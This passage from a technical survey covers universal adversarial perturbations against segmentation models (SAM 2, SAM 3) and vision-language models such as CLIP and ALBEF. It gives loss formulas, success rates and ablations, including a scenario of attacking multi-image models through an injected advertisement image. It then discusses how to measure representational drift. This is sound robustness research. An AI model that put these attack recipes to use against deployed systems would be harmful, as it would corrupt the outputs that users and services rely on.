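The paper adds all three terms together, but the optimiser has to minimise the mask term, and the published formulas for the second and third terms make sense only if it maximises them. A reimplementation should reverse the signs of those two terms.

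UAP-SAM2 draws altered frames towards natural images, whereas Han and colleagues' objective for SAM drives the pattern away from them. The memory term in UAP-SAM2 also conflicts with the older method, because it rewards differences between frames and would penalise a pattern that makes them all look alike. If each image altered by the older method has a similarity of 0.87 to the pattern and the remainders are unrelated, two altered images have a similarity of about $0.87^2\approx0.76$, well above the 0.55 of two clean ones. No published experiment compares the two objectives on the same model.

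On the smallest SAM 2 model, with point prompts and a perturbation budget of 10/255, UAP-SAM2 reduced the overlap with the correct masks to 37.0%, 42.5% and 33.7% on the video datasets YouTube-VOS, DAVIS and MOSE. SAM 2's average on clean inputs was above 76%. The best of seven adapted attacks reduced the overlap to 42.6%, 52.3% and 50.8%. With box prompts, UAP-SAM2 reduced it to between 45% and 49%. UAP-SAM2 was less consistent on still images. On MOSE stills with box prompts, for example, it reduced the overlap to 61.6%, while an adapted attack called S-RA reduced it to 53.6%. Removing any of the three terms in UAP-SAM2's objective weakened the attack, but the ablation doesn't compare the contrastive term with a plain cosine term, so the contrastive term's own contribution is unknown.

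### Attacks on SAM 3 without a contrastive term

SAM 3 finds every instance of a concept named in a short phrase. Two universal attacks on it from 2026 have no contrastive term. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) combines a plain feature distance with terms that lower the model's confidence and spoil its masks. Removing the feature distance weakened the attack more than removing any other term. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lowers the detector's confidence that the object is present, and trains on the points, boxes and phrases that are hardest to attack. For video, it replaces the memory term of UAP-SAM2 with one that makes the memory's changes between frames as different as possible in the altered and clean videos.

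Both studies also tested UAP-SAM2 on SAM 3, with conflicting results. Wang and colleagues found that it barely worked, lowering the average precision of the masks from 59.4% to only 56.8%, while their own method lowered it to 18.7%. In the other study, UAP-SAM2 was the second-best attack on still images. It cut the average overlap from 81.7% to 11.6%, compared with 2.5% for that study's own method.

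The two studies use different scores and budgets (8/255 and 10/255), but the amount of optimisation probably matters more. Wang and colleagues gave every method 100 images and two updates per image, for a total of 200 updates. The other study made 22,500 updates, using 1,500 frames one at a time for 15 passes. An objective with several competing terms may need far more than 200 updates, so testers comparing objectives should run each one until its score stops improving.

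## Objectives that break the match between images and text

A vision-language model is useful because it can compare images with text. To match an image with its caption, the model only has to place the image's embedding closer to that caption's embedding than to those of other captions. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with the others. The embeddings of the image and its caption are about 73 degrees apart, but a search still returns the right caption. An attack succeeds as soon as another caption ranks higher, even if the image's embedding has moved only slightly.

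CLIP matches images with text only by comparing their embeddings. ALBEF, TCL, X-VLM and BLIP, which were also used in these experiments, have additional layers in which image and text features attend to each other.

### The first universal attacks on aligned models

*AdvCLIP* (2023) constructs a universal patch against models built on a CLIP-type encoder. The attacker has the original encoder but not the versions others fine-tuned from it. The patch depends heavily on access to the original encoder. When Huang and colleagues tested it on nine CLIP-type encoders, it lowered classification performance by only about 3% on average.

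*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (2024) introduced ETU, which optimises a pattern for the image directly and does not change the text. To make the pattern transfer better, ETU uses both whole images and parts of them, and mixes training images with themselves and with each other.

Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, also adapted two older attacks, the original UAP algorithm and the generator GAP, by changing their losses to push each altered image away from its captions. Both performed poorly, especially on models other than the surrogate. GAP, the better of the two, succeeded on about 75% of images against the surrogate itself, but on only 20% on average against other models.

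Fang and colleagues blame the older attacks' narrow focus on the image. That can't be the whole explanation, because the adapted losses already used the captions' embeddings. But these attacks didn't alter the text or use wrong captions as targets for the image.

### A generator that receives the captions

Their own method, C-PGC, supplies both. It trains a generator as follows:

1. Start from a fixed 3 × 3 matrix of random noise. The generator enlarges it, layer by layer, into a pattern the size of an image.
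2. Between these layers, add cross-attention. The queries come from the generator's own features, and the keys and values come from the average embedding of the current image's captions.
3. Clip the pattern to the budget of 12/255 and add it to the image. Make copies of the clean and altered images at five sizes, with random noise added.
4. Draw a batch of caption sets at random and keep the set whose embeddings are farthest from the clean image's.
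5. Compute the loss and update the generator's weights. The surrogate model's weights stay fixed.

Training uses 30,000 captioned images and passes over them 40 times.

The generator's output in step 2 changes with the captions it receives, so it is not automatically universal. The pseudocode returns the pattern from the last training step, and a tester should likewise save one pattern and add it to every test image. Running the generator again with each test image's captions would make the attack input-specific.

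### The two losses

Write $x_i$ for the copies of the clean image, $x'_i$ for those of the altered image, $t_j$ for the image's own captions and $t'_k$ for the far captions. $E$ and $F$ are the image and text encoders. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}=\log\frac{\sum_{i,j}s(x'_i,t_j)}{\sum_{i,j}s(x'_i,t_j)+\sum_{i,k}s(x'_i,t'_k)},\qquad s(x,t)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\cos(E(x),F(t))}{\tau}\Big).$$

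The altered image is the anchor, its own captions are the negatives, and the far captions are the positives. A second loss pushes the altered image away from the clean one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dis}}=-\sum_{i,j}\lVert E(x'_i)-E(x_j)\rVert_2 .$$

The generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dis}}$.

For one image with one caption of each kind, the contrastive loss is easy to compute. Take the similarities from above, 0.30 for the image's own caption and 0.10 for the far one, and a temperature of 0.07, the value from which CLIP's training starts. Then

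$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}=\log\frac{e^{0.30/0.07}}{e^{0.30/0.07}+e^{0.10/0.07}}=\log\frac{72.7}{72.7+4.2}\approx-0.06 .$$

If the pattern swaps the two similarities, the loss becomes $\log(4.2/76.8)\approx-2.9$. C-PGC itself uses a temperature of 0.1, which gives a loss of −0.13 before the swap and −2.13 after it.

This is the ordinary contrastive loss with its sign reversed and the far captions as the only wrong answers. With the sign reversed, images that the pattern has already displaced dominate the average, as they do with untargeted cross-entropy. This happens because the gradient with respect to the gap between the two similarities is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the fraction inside the logarithm. In the example, $1-p$ is 0.05 while the image still matches its caption and 0.95 after the swap. InfoNCE with the far caption as the positive, $-\log(1-p)$, would reverse the two weights,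 giving more weight to images that still match. The distance loss doesn't fade for these images, which may be one reason why adding it helps.

### A universal word

C-PGC also trains a generator for text, with the roles of images and text reversed. The altered caption is the anchor, its own image is the negative, and the farthest image in a random batch is the positive. The generator outputs an embedding, which the method converts to the nearest usable word. The attacker then replaces one word in every caption with this word.

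The method uses the same new word in every sentence but chooses which word to replace each time. It masks one word at a time and replaces the one whose absence changes the sentence's embedding most. The attacker therefore has to run a text encoder on every new sentence, but can add the image pattern to a new image without this step.

A single word can also change what a sentence means. In one published example, the universal word turns "A superhero is riding a horse" into "A superhero is getting a horse", so some changed answers are reasonable responses to a different sentence. To isolate the effect of the image pattern, a tester should measure success with the pattern alone, the word alone and both together.

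Other researchers have since attacked both inputs. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, combine a universal image pattern with universal words. *MADA-Attack* disturbs attention to both images and text, on the grounds that earlier universal attacks had overlooked the text's structure.

C-PGC optimises its pattern and its word separately, which Fang and colleagues list as a limitation. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) adds a term that aligns the gradients of the two perturbations so that they work together. But its text perturbation is a shift in embedding space, so an attacker who can only type a prompt couldn't apply it directly.

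### Success rates on six models

Fang and colleagues tested C-PGC mainly on retrieval with Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. In text retrieval, the model gets an image and ranks captions, and in image retrieval it gets a caption and ranks images. The success rate is the share of correct top-ranked results that the attack makes wrong. The table gives the rate on the surrogate and the average over the other five models, computed from the published results.

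| Surrogate | Text retrieval, surrogate | Text retrieval, other five | Image retrieval, surrogate | Image retrieval, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 90.1% | 45.0% | 88.8% | 59.7% |
| TCL | 94.9% | 40.2% | 90.6% | 56.0% |
| X-VLM | 93.3% | 37.7% | 91.9% | 57.8% |
| CLIP, transformer | 88.9% | 31.4% | 93.1% | 47.4% |
| CLIP, convolutional | 96.5% | 25.3% | 94.2% | 49.2% |
| BLIP | 71.8% | 35.3% | 82.8% | 50.3% |
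| **C-PGC, average** | 89.3% | 35.8% | 90.2% | 53.4% |
| **ETU, average** | 82.8% | 21.1% | 87.3% | 32.6% |
| **GAP, average** | 74.8% | 19.8% | 82.3% | 31.9% |

Transfer varies widely within these averages. For text retrieval, the lowest rate is 14.9%, from TCL to X-VLM, and the highest is 66.1%, from the transformer version of CLIP to the convolutional one. The two CLIP models were trained on the same data, which probably accounts for much of the 66.1%.

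C-PGC's advantage over ETU is largest in transfer, at 15 points for text retrieval and 21 for image retrieval. But C-PGC changes a word as well as the image, while ETU changes only the image, so an unknown part of this advantage comes from the word. The word matters most in image retrieval, where it alters the query itself, and C-PGC's lead is larger there. Fang and colleagues also found that changing more words had a particularly strong effect on transfer.

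The transferred attacks usually leave a correct caption near the top. With ALBEF as the surrogate, their average success rate on the other five models is 45.0% if success means keeping correct captions out of first place, but 16.9% if it means removing every correct caption from the first ten places. On ALBEF itself, the rate falls only from 90.1% to 80.5%. Transferred attacks would therefore affect a search engine that shows ten results much less than the first-place rates suggest.

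The embeddings don't have to move far for these changes in rank. According to the conference supplement, *One Perturbation is Enough* (2025), C-PGC increased the distance between images and their captions on ALBEF by 8.8 and ETU by 8.7, presumably in percent. The swap in the worked example increases this distance by 13%. Although the two attacks increased the distance almost equally, C-PGC's success rate for text retrieval was 90.1% and ETU's was 78.0%, so the average distance is a poor guide to success.

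For text retrieval on MSCOCO, a larger captioned collection, C-PGC averaged 96.2% on the surrogate and 57.3% on the other models. The comparison with GAP on MSCOCO is unreliable for two surrogates, BLIP and the convolutional CLIP, because the published figures are identical to those for Flickr30K. A pattern and word trained on one collection usually worked on the other. For example, the pair trained on Flickr30K with ALBEF succeeded on 96.8% of MSCOCO images, about as many as the pair trained on MSCOCO.

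The attack also affects tasks beyond ranking. BLIP's captions for altered images scored 62.5 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, compared with 133.3 for clean images. When the attack used ALBEF as the surrogate, the score was 92.5.

### Removing the contrastive term

Fang and colleagues used ALBEF as the surrogate to test which parts of the method matter. These are the text-retrieval results on Flickr30K, again with averages over the other five models:

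| Version | ALBEF | Other five |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.1% | 45.0% |
| No contrastive loss | 76.5% | 33.1% |
| No distance loss | 79.5% | 42.2% |
| Random captions as positives | 61.9% | 39.4% |
| No cross-attention | 85.2% | 36.0% |
| Cosine similarity to own captions in place of the contrastive loss | 65.2% | 37.0% |
| Squared distance to own captions in place of the contrastive loss | 81.1% | 38.2% |

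Removing the contrastive loss lowers transfer success by 12 points, or by seven if squared distance to the captions replaces it. The drop without a replacement varies greatly between victim models, from 27 points on TCL and 18 on BLIP to 0.1 on the transformer version of CLIP. TCL's design closely follows that of ALBEF, the surrogate, so the contrastive loss may mainly help on models that resemble the surrogate.

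Using random captions as positives reduces success on the surrogate to 61.9%, which is lower than with no contrastive loss. Some random captions may fit the image fairly well, so moving the image towards them does little to break the match. Random captions also give each training image an arbitrary target, which makes it harder to find one pattern that works for all of them.

These are the figures to use for the contrastive loss alone. The supplement's separate comparison of losses also has a row for this version, but most of the numbers in it are the same as those in the row without the contrastive loss.

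### The objection to symmetric losses

C-PGC treats images and text symmetrically, using the same kind of generator and the same losses for both. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, argue that this symmetry is why universal attacks transfer poorly. In their view, symmetric objectives do not account for the different roles of images and text, and objectives that compare whole distributions do not account for the relations between individual embeddings.

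A small example shows one way in which the roles differ. Suppose a pattern moves every image embedding in the same direction, which adds 0.25 to every image's score with caption B and leaves the scores with caption A unchanged:

| | Caption A, clean | Caption B, clean | Caption A, altered | Caption B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (correct caption: A) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Image 2 (correct caption: B) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

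Image 1 now retrieves caption B, so text retrieval is wrong for one of the two images. Caption A still retrieves image 1 and caption B still retrieves image 2, because the shift raises both images' scores with B equally. A shift that all images share can therefore damage text retrieval without affecting image retrieval.

Real patterns don't shift all images equally, so they harm both text retrieval and image retrieval. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, which altered only images, every method harmed text retrieval more. The ETU figures above show the opposite, possibly because of the scoring. Each image in Flickr30K has several correct captions, any of which counts, but each caption has only one correct image.

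Ye, Li and colleagues propose ARG-Attack, which optimises the pattern directly with three losses. The first, based on cosine similarity, moves the image features away from their original meaning. The second pulls the altered images' embeddings towards a shared centre, and the third breaks the match between images and text. The method doesn't depend on the loss used to train the victim model. An update rule modelled on Adam steadies the optimisation.

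In experiments on several models and tasks, ARG-Attack was competitive with earlier methods when the surrogate was also the victim, and it transferred significantly better to other models. This shows that a universal attack doesn't need C-PGC's contrastive loss to transfer well, but it is weaker evidence for the argument about symmetry. The first loss resembles older feature losses that don't involve text, and the second would make altered images resemble one another, which strong universal patterns tend to do anyway. Testing the argument would require making the objective symmetric while keeping the optimiser and the other losses the same.

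### Models that read several images

When a model answers questions about several images, an attacker may control only some of them. Someone who places an advertisement on a web page, for example, controls one or two of the images that the model reads and can't choose their order. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) presents a universal attack designed for this situation. The attack learns a small set of fixed patterns, normally two, and adds them to two of the images, leaving the others unchanged.

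LAMP optimises the patterns through the whole surrogate, including the language model, so it can attack the match between images and text where the model uses it to form an answer. The objective has five terms, none of them contrastive:

- The first lowers the probability of each correct word in the answer.
- The second lowers the cosine similarity between clean and altered hidden states in the language model's layers.
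- The third makes the attention patterns for clean and altered inputs as different as possible. It uses a version of the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest mismatch between two sets instead of the average.
- The fourth, called the contagious loss, increases the attention that clean images and text pay to the altered images.
- The fifth reduces the attention that image features pay to labels such as "image 2", so that the attack depends less on the order of the images.

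Let $\bar a_{ij}$ be the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, averaged over the language model's layers and over the parallel attention heads in each layer. The contagious loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contagious}}=-\sum_{i\ \text{clean}}\;\sum_{j\ \text{altered}}\bar a_{ij}.$$

The first sum is over the clean tokens and the second is over the tokens of the altered images, where a token is one of the vectors into which the model divides its input. The loss rewards only the amount of attention, so the other terms must make the altered images pass on harmful information.

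LAMP was trained on Mantis-CLIP as the surrogate model, using 17,000 examples and a perturbation budget of 12/255. Its success rate averaged 75.8% over seven models and five sets of multi-image questions, compared with 56.3% for the strongest earlier attack in each case. On Mantis-CLIP itself, LAMP averaged 71.9% and C-PGC 44.2%. Altering two images worked much better than altering one, but altering more than two added little.

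These success rates are hard to interpret without a baseline because they count wrong answers. On NLVR2, where the model decides whether a statement about two images is true, guessing would be wrong half the time, and LAMP's rate on Mantis-CLIP was 52.7%. LAMP's average rates on the six other models were at least as high as on the surrogate, reaching 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat, which is unusual for a transferred attack. If the count includes questions that a model gets wrong without any attack, weaker models would have higher rates from the start. Comparing attacks on the same model and questions is safer, and LAMP has a clear lead in that comparison.

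The contribution of the contagious loss is uncertain. In the main ablation, removing it lowered success on one set of questions from 73.4% to 70.3%, but an appendix lists 61.1% for the same set without it. Also removing the fifth term lowered success only to 68.7%, so either the 61.1% comes from a different setup or one of the figures is wrong.

### Contrastive or plain cosine loss

Huang and colleagues chose their plain cosine loss, which ignores text, because it works on many different encoders at once. Even with a single surrogate, it did about as well as the specialised methods. These are the average relative falls in performance on nine CLIP-type encoders, using the best published version of C-PGC and ETU and altering only the images:

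| Method | Classification, eight datasets | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC | 51.6% | 43.8% | 35.7% |
| ETU | 49.8% | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Plain cosine loss | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.5% |

It may seem odd that a loss without captions can break the match with captions. Let $e$ be the clean embedding, and suppose that the altered one has a cosine similarity of $c$ with it. The altered embedding is then $c\,e+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,u$, where $u$ is a direction at right angles to $e$. In the earlier example, the image's own caption led the far one by 0.20. After the attack, the lead is

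$$0.20\,c+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\big(u\cdot t_{\text{own}}-u\cdot t_{\text{far}}\big).$$

At $c=0.9$, the far caption scores higher only if its similarity to $u$ exceeds the other caption's by more than 0.41. At $c=0.2$, a margin of just over 0.04 is enough. With thousands of captions, some wrong caption is likely to have that margin, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a target caption.

Despite the near-tie in the table, the better method varied by dataset. The plain cosine loss did better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of traffic signs, all of which have small images. On ImageNet, C-PGC lowered performance by 40.4% and the cosine loss by 31.2%, even though the cosine pattern's training images came from ImageNet.

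Part of C-PGC's lead may come from the choice of encoders attacked. The nine include the CLIP model on which the best C-PGC and ETU patterns were made. Huang and colleagues exclude this model from their results for individual encoders, but if the averages include it, one of the nine tests is white-box. If C-PGC lowered that model's performance on ImageNet by 95%, for example, the average drop over the other eight would be only 33.6%, close to the cosine loss's average.

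The surrogate makes a much bigger difference than the loss. C-PGC's classification figure falls from 51.6% to about 24% when the surrogate is a convolutional CLIP model instead of a transformer. The plain cosine pattern also came from a different surrogate and different training images, so the three-point gap between it and C-PGC is weak evidence about the losses.

On four large vision-language models, the plain cosine loss beat both C-PGC and ETU in 10 of 16 tests of captioning and question answering. When it could select from 16 surrogates instead of using one, the average drop in classification performance it caused grew by 21 points. ETU's loss, used with the same selection method, did slightly worse with 16 surrogates than with one. Nobody has reported this test for C-PGC's loss, so it is unclear whether contrastive losses in general fail to benefit from more surrogates.

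The ablation by Fang and colleagues is the best evidence for the contrastive loss, since it changes only the loss. But it uses a single surrogate, ALBEF, and doesn't include a cosine loss between clean and altered images. The contrastive loss also made almost no difference on the transformer version of CLIP, which fits with the near-tie on CLIP-type encoders. On Segment Anything, a plain feature distance came close to the contrastive result.

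For a CLIP-type encoder, the plain cosine loss is the sensible first choice because it needs no captions or text encoder, and there is only weak evidence that any other loss works better. For models like ALBEF and TCL, C-PGC's loss is also worth running, with the same surrogate, images and budget, and the captions left unchanged.

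## How to measure a change in representations

Scores such as fooling ratios and retrieval success describe a model's output. Measuring what a pattern does inside the model requires comparing the features of clean and altered images, and no single measure is enough. One of the most popular measures doesn't change when every image's features shift by the same amount, which is a likely effect of adding the same pattern to every image.

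### Images, layers and controls

The comparison works as follows:

1. Choose at least 1,000 images that played no part in optimising the pattern, and use the same ones throughout.
2. Make several versions of each image: clean, with the UAP, with random noise, and with an input-specific perturbation.
3. Clip the pixels to their valid range, switch off random cropping and dropout, and store the logits and the features at several layers.
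4. Run the clean images twice. Any difference between the two runs is leftover randomness.
5. Compute every measure for the UAP and for each control.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, recorded four evenly spaced layers per encoder, which is a sensible default. The last hidden layer and the layer that the attack targeted are also worth recording. A large change at the targeted layer shows only that the optimiser worked, so the other layers are more informative. In a convolutional layer, the tester can keep the activations at every position or average over positions, but averaging hides changes that only move features around the image.

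Random noise of the same size as the UAP shows how much change comes from the size of the perturbation alone, but whether the sizes match depends on how they are measured. Uniform noise between −10 and 10 has the same maximum as a UAP with a budget of 10, but its root-mean-square size is 5.8, while that of a UAP with most of its pixels at the limit is close to 10. Shuffling the positions of the UAP's pixels avoids this problem because it destroys the structure but keeps the size the same under every norm.

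An input-specific attack with the same budget shows what a perturbation can do when tailored to each image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that such attacks can change the label while the logits still resemble those of the clean image more than those of the perturbation. A changed label therefore doesn't imply that the perturbation has replaced the image's features.

The similarity between unrelated clean images provides a scale for judging how much a perturbation changes a representation. In Segment Anything's encoder, two random photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.55, so a similarity of 0.6 between an image and its altered version would be a severe change. The same 0.6 would be a milder change in an encoder where unrelated images have a similarity near zero.

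### How far each image moves

Let $h_i$ be the features of clean image $i$ and $h'_i$ its features with the pattern added. The mean cosine similarity over $n$ images is

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\cos(h_i,h'_i).$$

A relative distance registers changes of length as well as direction. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, divide the average displacement by the median distance between clean images:

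$$D=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert h'_i-h_i\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_{i<j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert}.$$

When $D=1$, an image's features have moved, on average, as far as the typical distance between the features of two different images. $D$ is also more sensitive than cosine similarity to small changes, because it grows in proportion to the displacement. A displacement perpendicular to the features and a tenth as long lowers the cosine similarity only from 1 to 0.995, and half that displacement lowers it by about a quarter as much.

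Ismalej and colleagues report the share of altered images whose own clean version is among their ten nearest clean neighbours. This measures how often an altered image is still recognisable among the others, which neither average shows.

### CKA and the shared shift

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of a whole set of images instead of following each image. Put the clean features in a matrix $X$ and the altered ones in $Y$, with one row per image, and subtract each column's mean to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Linear CKA, as defined by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

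$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert\tilde Y^\top\tilde X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\tilde X^\top\tilde X\rVert_F\,\lVert\tilde Y^\top\tilde Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent calculation lists the dot products between all pairs of centred images, once for $X$ and once for $Y$, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. A score of 1 means that the images have the same arrangement, up to a rotation, a change of overall scale and a shift.

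Cosine similarity can mislead when a perturbation shifts every image's features by the same amount. Suppose three images have features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and a pattern adds $(5,0)$ to each. The features become $(6,0)$, $(5,1)$ and $(6,1)$. Their cosine similarities to the clean features are 1, 0.20 and 0.81, a mean of 0.67. The features of the first two images were at right angles and now have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A classifier that picks the larger of the two features would move the second image from class 2 to class 1.

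CKA stays at exactly 1. The clean features have a mean of $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$ and the altered ones a mean of $(5\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$. Subtracting the means leaves $(\tfrac13,-\tfrac23)$, $(-\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ in both cases, so the formula compares a matrix with itself. CKA can't detect a pattern that shifts every image's features by the same vector, however large the shift.

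Leaving out the centring lowers the score only to 0.87, which is still high for a shift five times as long as the typical distance between the images. *ACE* (2026), which uses CKA to group similar components of a language model, found little difference between the centred and uncentred versions.

CKA has this property because it is usually used to compare different networks, whose features have no common axes or origin. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write that a measure should be unaffected by exactly those transformations that leave two representations equivalent. They list CKA among the measures that a shift doesn't affect. But clean and altered features feed into the same next layer of the same network, and that layer responds differently after a shift or a rotation. The shifted or rotated features are therefore not equivalent to the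 originals in that sense, so direct measures such as $C$ and $D$ should come first and CKA should supplement them.

One more number exposes the shared shift. If $\Delta_i=h'_i-h_i$ is the displacement of image $i$, the shared part of the movement is

$$S=\frac{\big\lVert\frac1n\sum_i\Delta_i\big\rVert^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2}.$$

$S$ is 1 if every image's representation moves identically and about $1/n$ if the displacements are unrelated. A CKA near 1, a large $D$ and an $S$ near 1 together suggest that the perturbation shifts all the representations in about the same way.

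Cosine similarity and CKA can each miss a change that the other detects. For example, if only the first image moves, from $(1,0)$ to $(6,0)$, its direction doesn't change, so the mean cosine is exactly 1, but CKA falls to 0.87 because that image now lies far from the others.

### How many images CKA needs

Plain CKA is too high when there are few images. As *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows, the score drifts towards 1 even for unrelated random matrices if the features outnumber the samples. For two independent matrices of Gaussian noise, each with $n$ images and $p$ features, the expected score is approximately

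$$\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

With 100 images and 2,048 features, the similarity score is about 0.95 even when no trace of the original arrangement is left, so a tester could wrongly conclude that a pattern had done almost nothing. With 10,000 images, the score is 0.17. The bias is smaller for real features because they depend on one another, but it always makes an attack look weaker than it is.

Corrected estimators, such as the one Lehmann and colleagues use, leave out each image's comparison with itself. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no estimator can completely remove the bias from CKA. For small samples, they recommend the squared distance between the two centred sets of dot products, because it has an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error depends on the number of images and recorded units but not on the dimension of the input, so high-resolution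 images don't need a larger sample. Unlike CKA, this distance detects a change in overall scale, but like CKA, it subtracts the means and so misses a shift shared by all images.

Xiong and colleagues estimate the score's uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recomputing it on random resamples of the images and units. The bootstrap is unreliable when the two representations are almost the same, as they may be under weak random noise. A permutation test is a better choice in that case.

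*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower CKA when it is added to one of two otherwise identical representations. A drop in CKA under a UAP is therefore informative only if it is clearly larger than the drop under shuffled noise.

### Collapse and crowding

A pattern can also reduce the variety of the features. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the features use:

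$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $\tilde X^\top\tilde X$, each proportional to the variance along one direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If a single direction has all the variance, it is 1. Effective rank serves the same purpose but uses the entropy of the normalised singular values.

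CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, so it can miss this kind of collapse. Suppose one direction has half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally. If a pattern removes all the variance along those 100 directions, the participation ratio falls from about 4 to 1, but CKA is still 0.995.

The participation ratio depends on centring too. In the three-point example, shifting every image by $(5,0)$ leaves the centred ratio at 1.6 but lowers the uncentred one from 1.6 to 1.02. A drop in the uncentred ratio may therefore mean only that all the images have moved in the same direction. Lehmann and colleagues define the ratio without mentioning centring, so comparing results with theirs requires checking which version they used.

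Dominant labels suggest a further measure, the mean similarity between different altered images:

$$M=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h'_i,h'_j).$$

It rises when images crowd into one direction, but it doesn't distinguish between two causes. The images may have moved together while keeping their distances from one another, or they may have moved closer to one another. The total variance of the altered features, divided by that of the clean ones, separates the two. The table applies all the measures to the three-point example, with a third change in which every image moves nine tenths of the way to the common mean:

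| Measure | Clean | All images shifted by (5,0) | Only the first shifted by (5,0) | All pulled towards the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine to clean, $C$ | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Relative distance, $D$ | 0 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.59 |
| Shared part of the movement, $S$ | – | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Participation ratio, centred | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Similarity between images, $M$ | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
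| Variance relative to clean | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.01 |

The last column is more worrying for CKA. The images have lost 99% of their variance, so a little noise in later layers could make them indistinguishable. But CKA and the participation ratio are unchanged because neither depends on overall scale.

### Correlation between logit vectors

For classifiers, Zhang, Benz and colleagues compare whole logit vectors with the Pearson correlation coefficient. For logit vectors $a$ and $c$ over $K$ classes, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar c$, it is

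$$r(a,c)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^K(a_k-\bar a)(c_k-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_k(a_k-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k(c_k-\bar c)^2}}.$$

The correlation subtracts the mean over the classes for one input, whereas CKA subtracts the mean over images. A shift that raises the same few logits on every image therefore still affects the correlation. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits doesn't affect it, which is appropriate because the softmax probabilities don't change either.

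The tester computes the logits of the image alone, the pattern alone and their sum. The correlation between the sum's logits and the image's indicates how much of the image's response survives, and the correlation with the pattern's logits indicates how much of the response comes from the pattern. This measure is good at identifying a dominant input when there is one. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested it by adding together 1,000 random pairs of photographs. For 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these cases that photograph had the higher correlation. The other 555 sums received a new label, and their two correlations were closer together, averaging 0.63 and 0.33.

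Moderate noise had little effect by comparison. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to one photograph, with pixel values between 0 and 1, still left a correlation of 0.91 between the original and noisy logits.

The correlation gives every class the same weight, so it can miss a changed label. The logits $(10,\,9.9,\,0,\,0)$ and $(9.9,\,10,\,0,\,0)$ have a correlation of 0.9999 but different top classes. The correlation can also fall because of changes in the logits of unlikely classes. Reports of the correlation should always include the fooling ratio on the same images.

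### The gap between matched and unmatched captions

For a model such as CLIP, the tester also measures how well images still match their captions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, point out that an image perturbation leaves the text embeddings where they are, so the tester has to compute them only once. With $E$ and $F$ as the image and text encoders and $t_i$ as the caption of image $x_i$, the matched-pair gap is

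$$G=\frac1n\sum_i\cos\big(E(x_i+v),F(t_i)\big)-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(E(x_i+v),F(t_j)\big).$$

A gap near zero means that, on average, the model no longer distinguishes right captions from wrong ones. If several captions are correct for an image, the second sum should exclude them. For classification, class names replace captions.

A shared shift is a problem here as well. In the two-image example of the previous section, a pattern raised both images' scores with caption B by 0.25. This raises the mean score of matched pairs from 0.30 to 0.425 and that of unmatched pairs from 0.10 to 0.225. The gap stays at 0.20 because both means rise by the same amount, yet image 1 now retrieves the wrong caption.

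The remedy is to compute a margin for each image, the score of its own caption minus the highest score of any wrong caption. For image 1, the margin falls from 0.20 to −0.05. The share of images with a negative margin is the error rate in text retrieval, and the distribution of margins shows how close the remaining images are to failing.

### Good practice in recent drift studies

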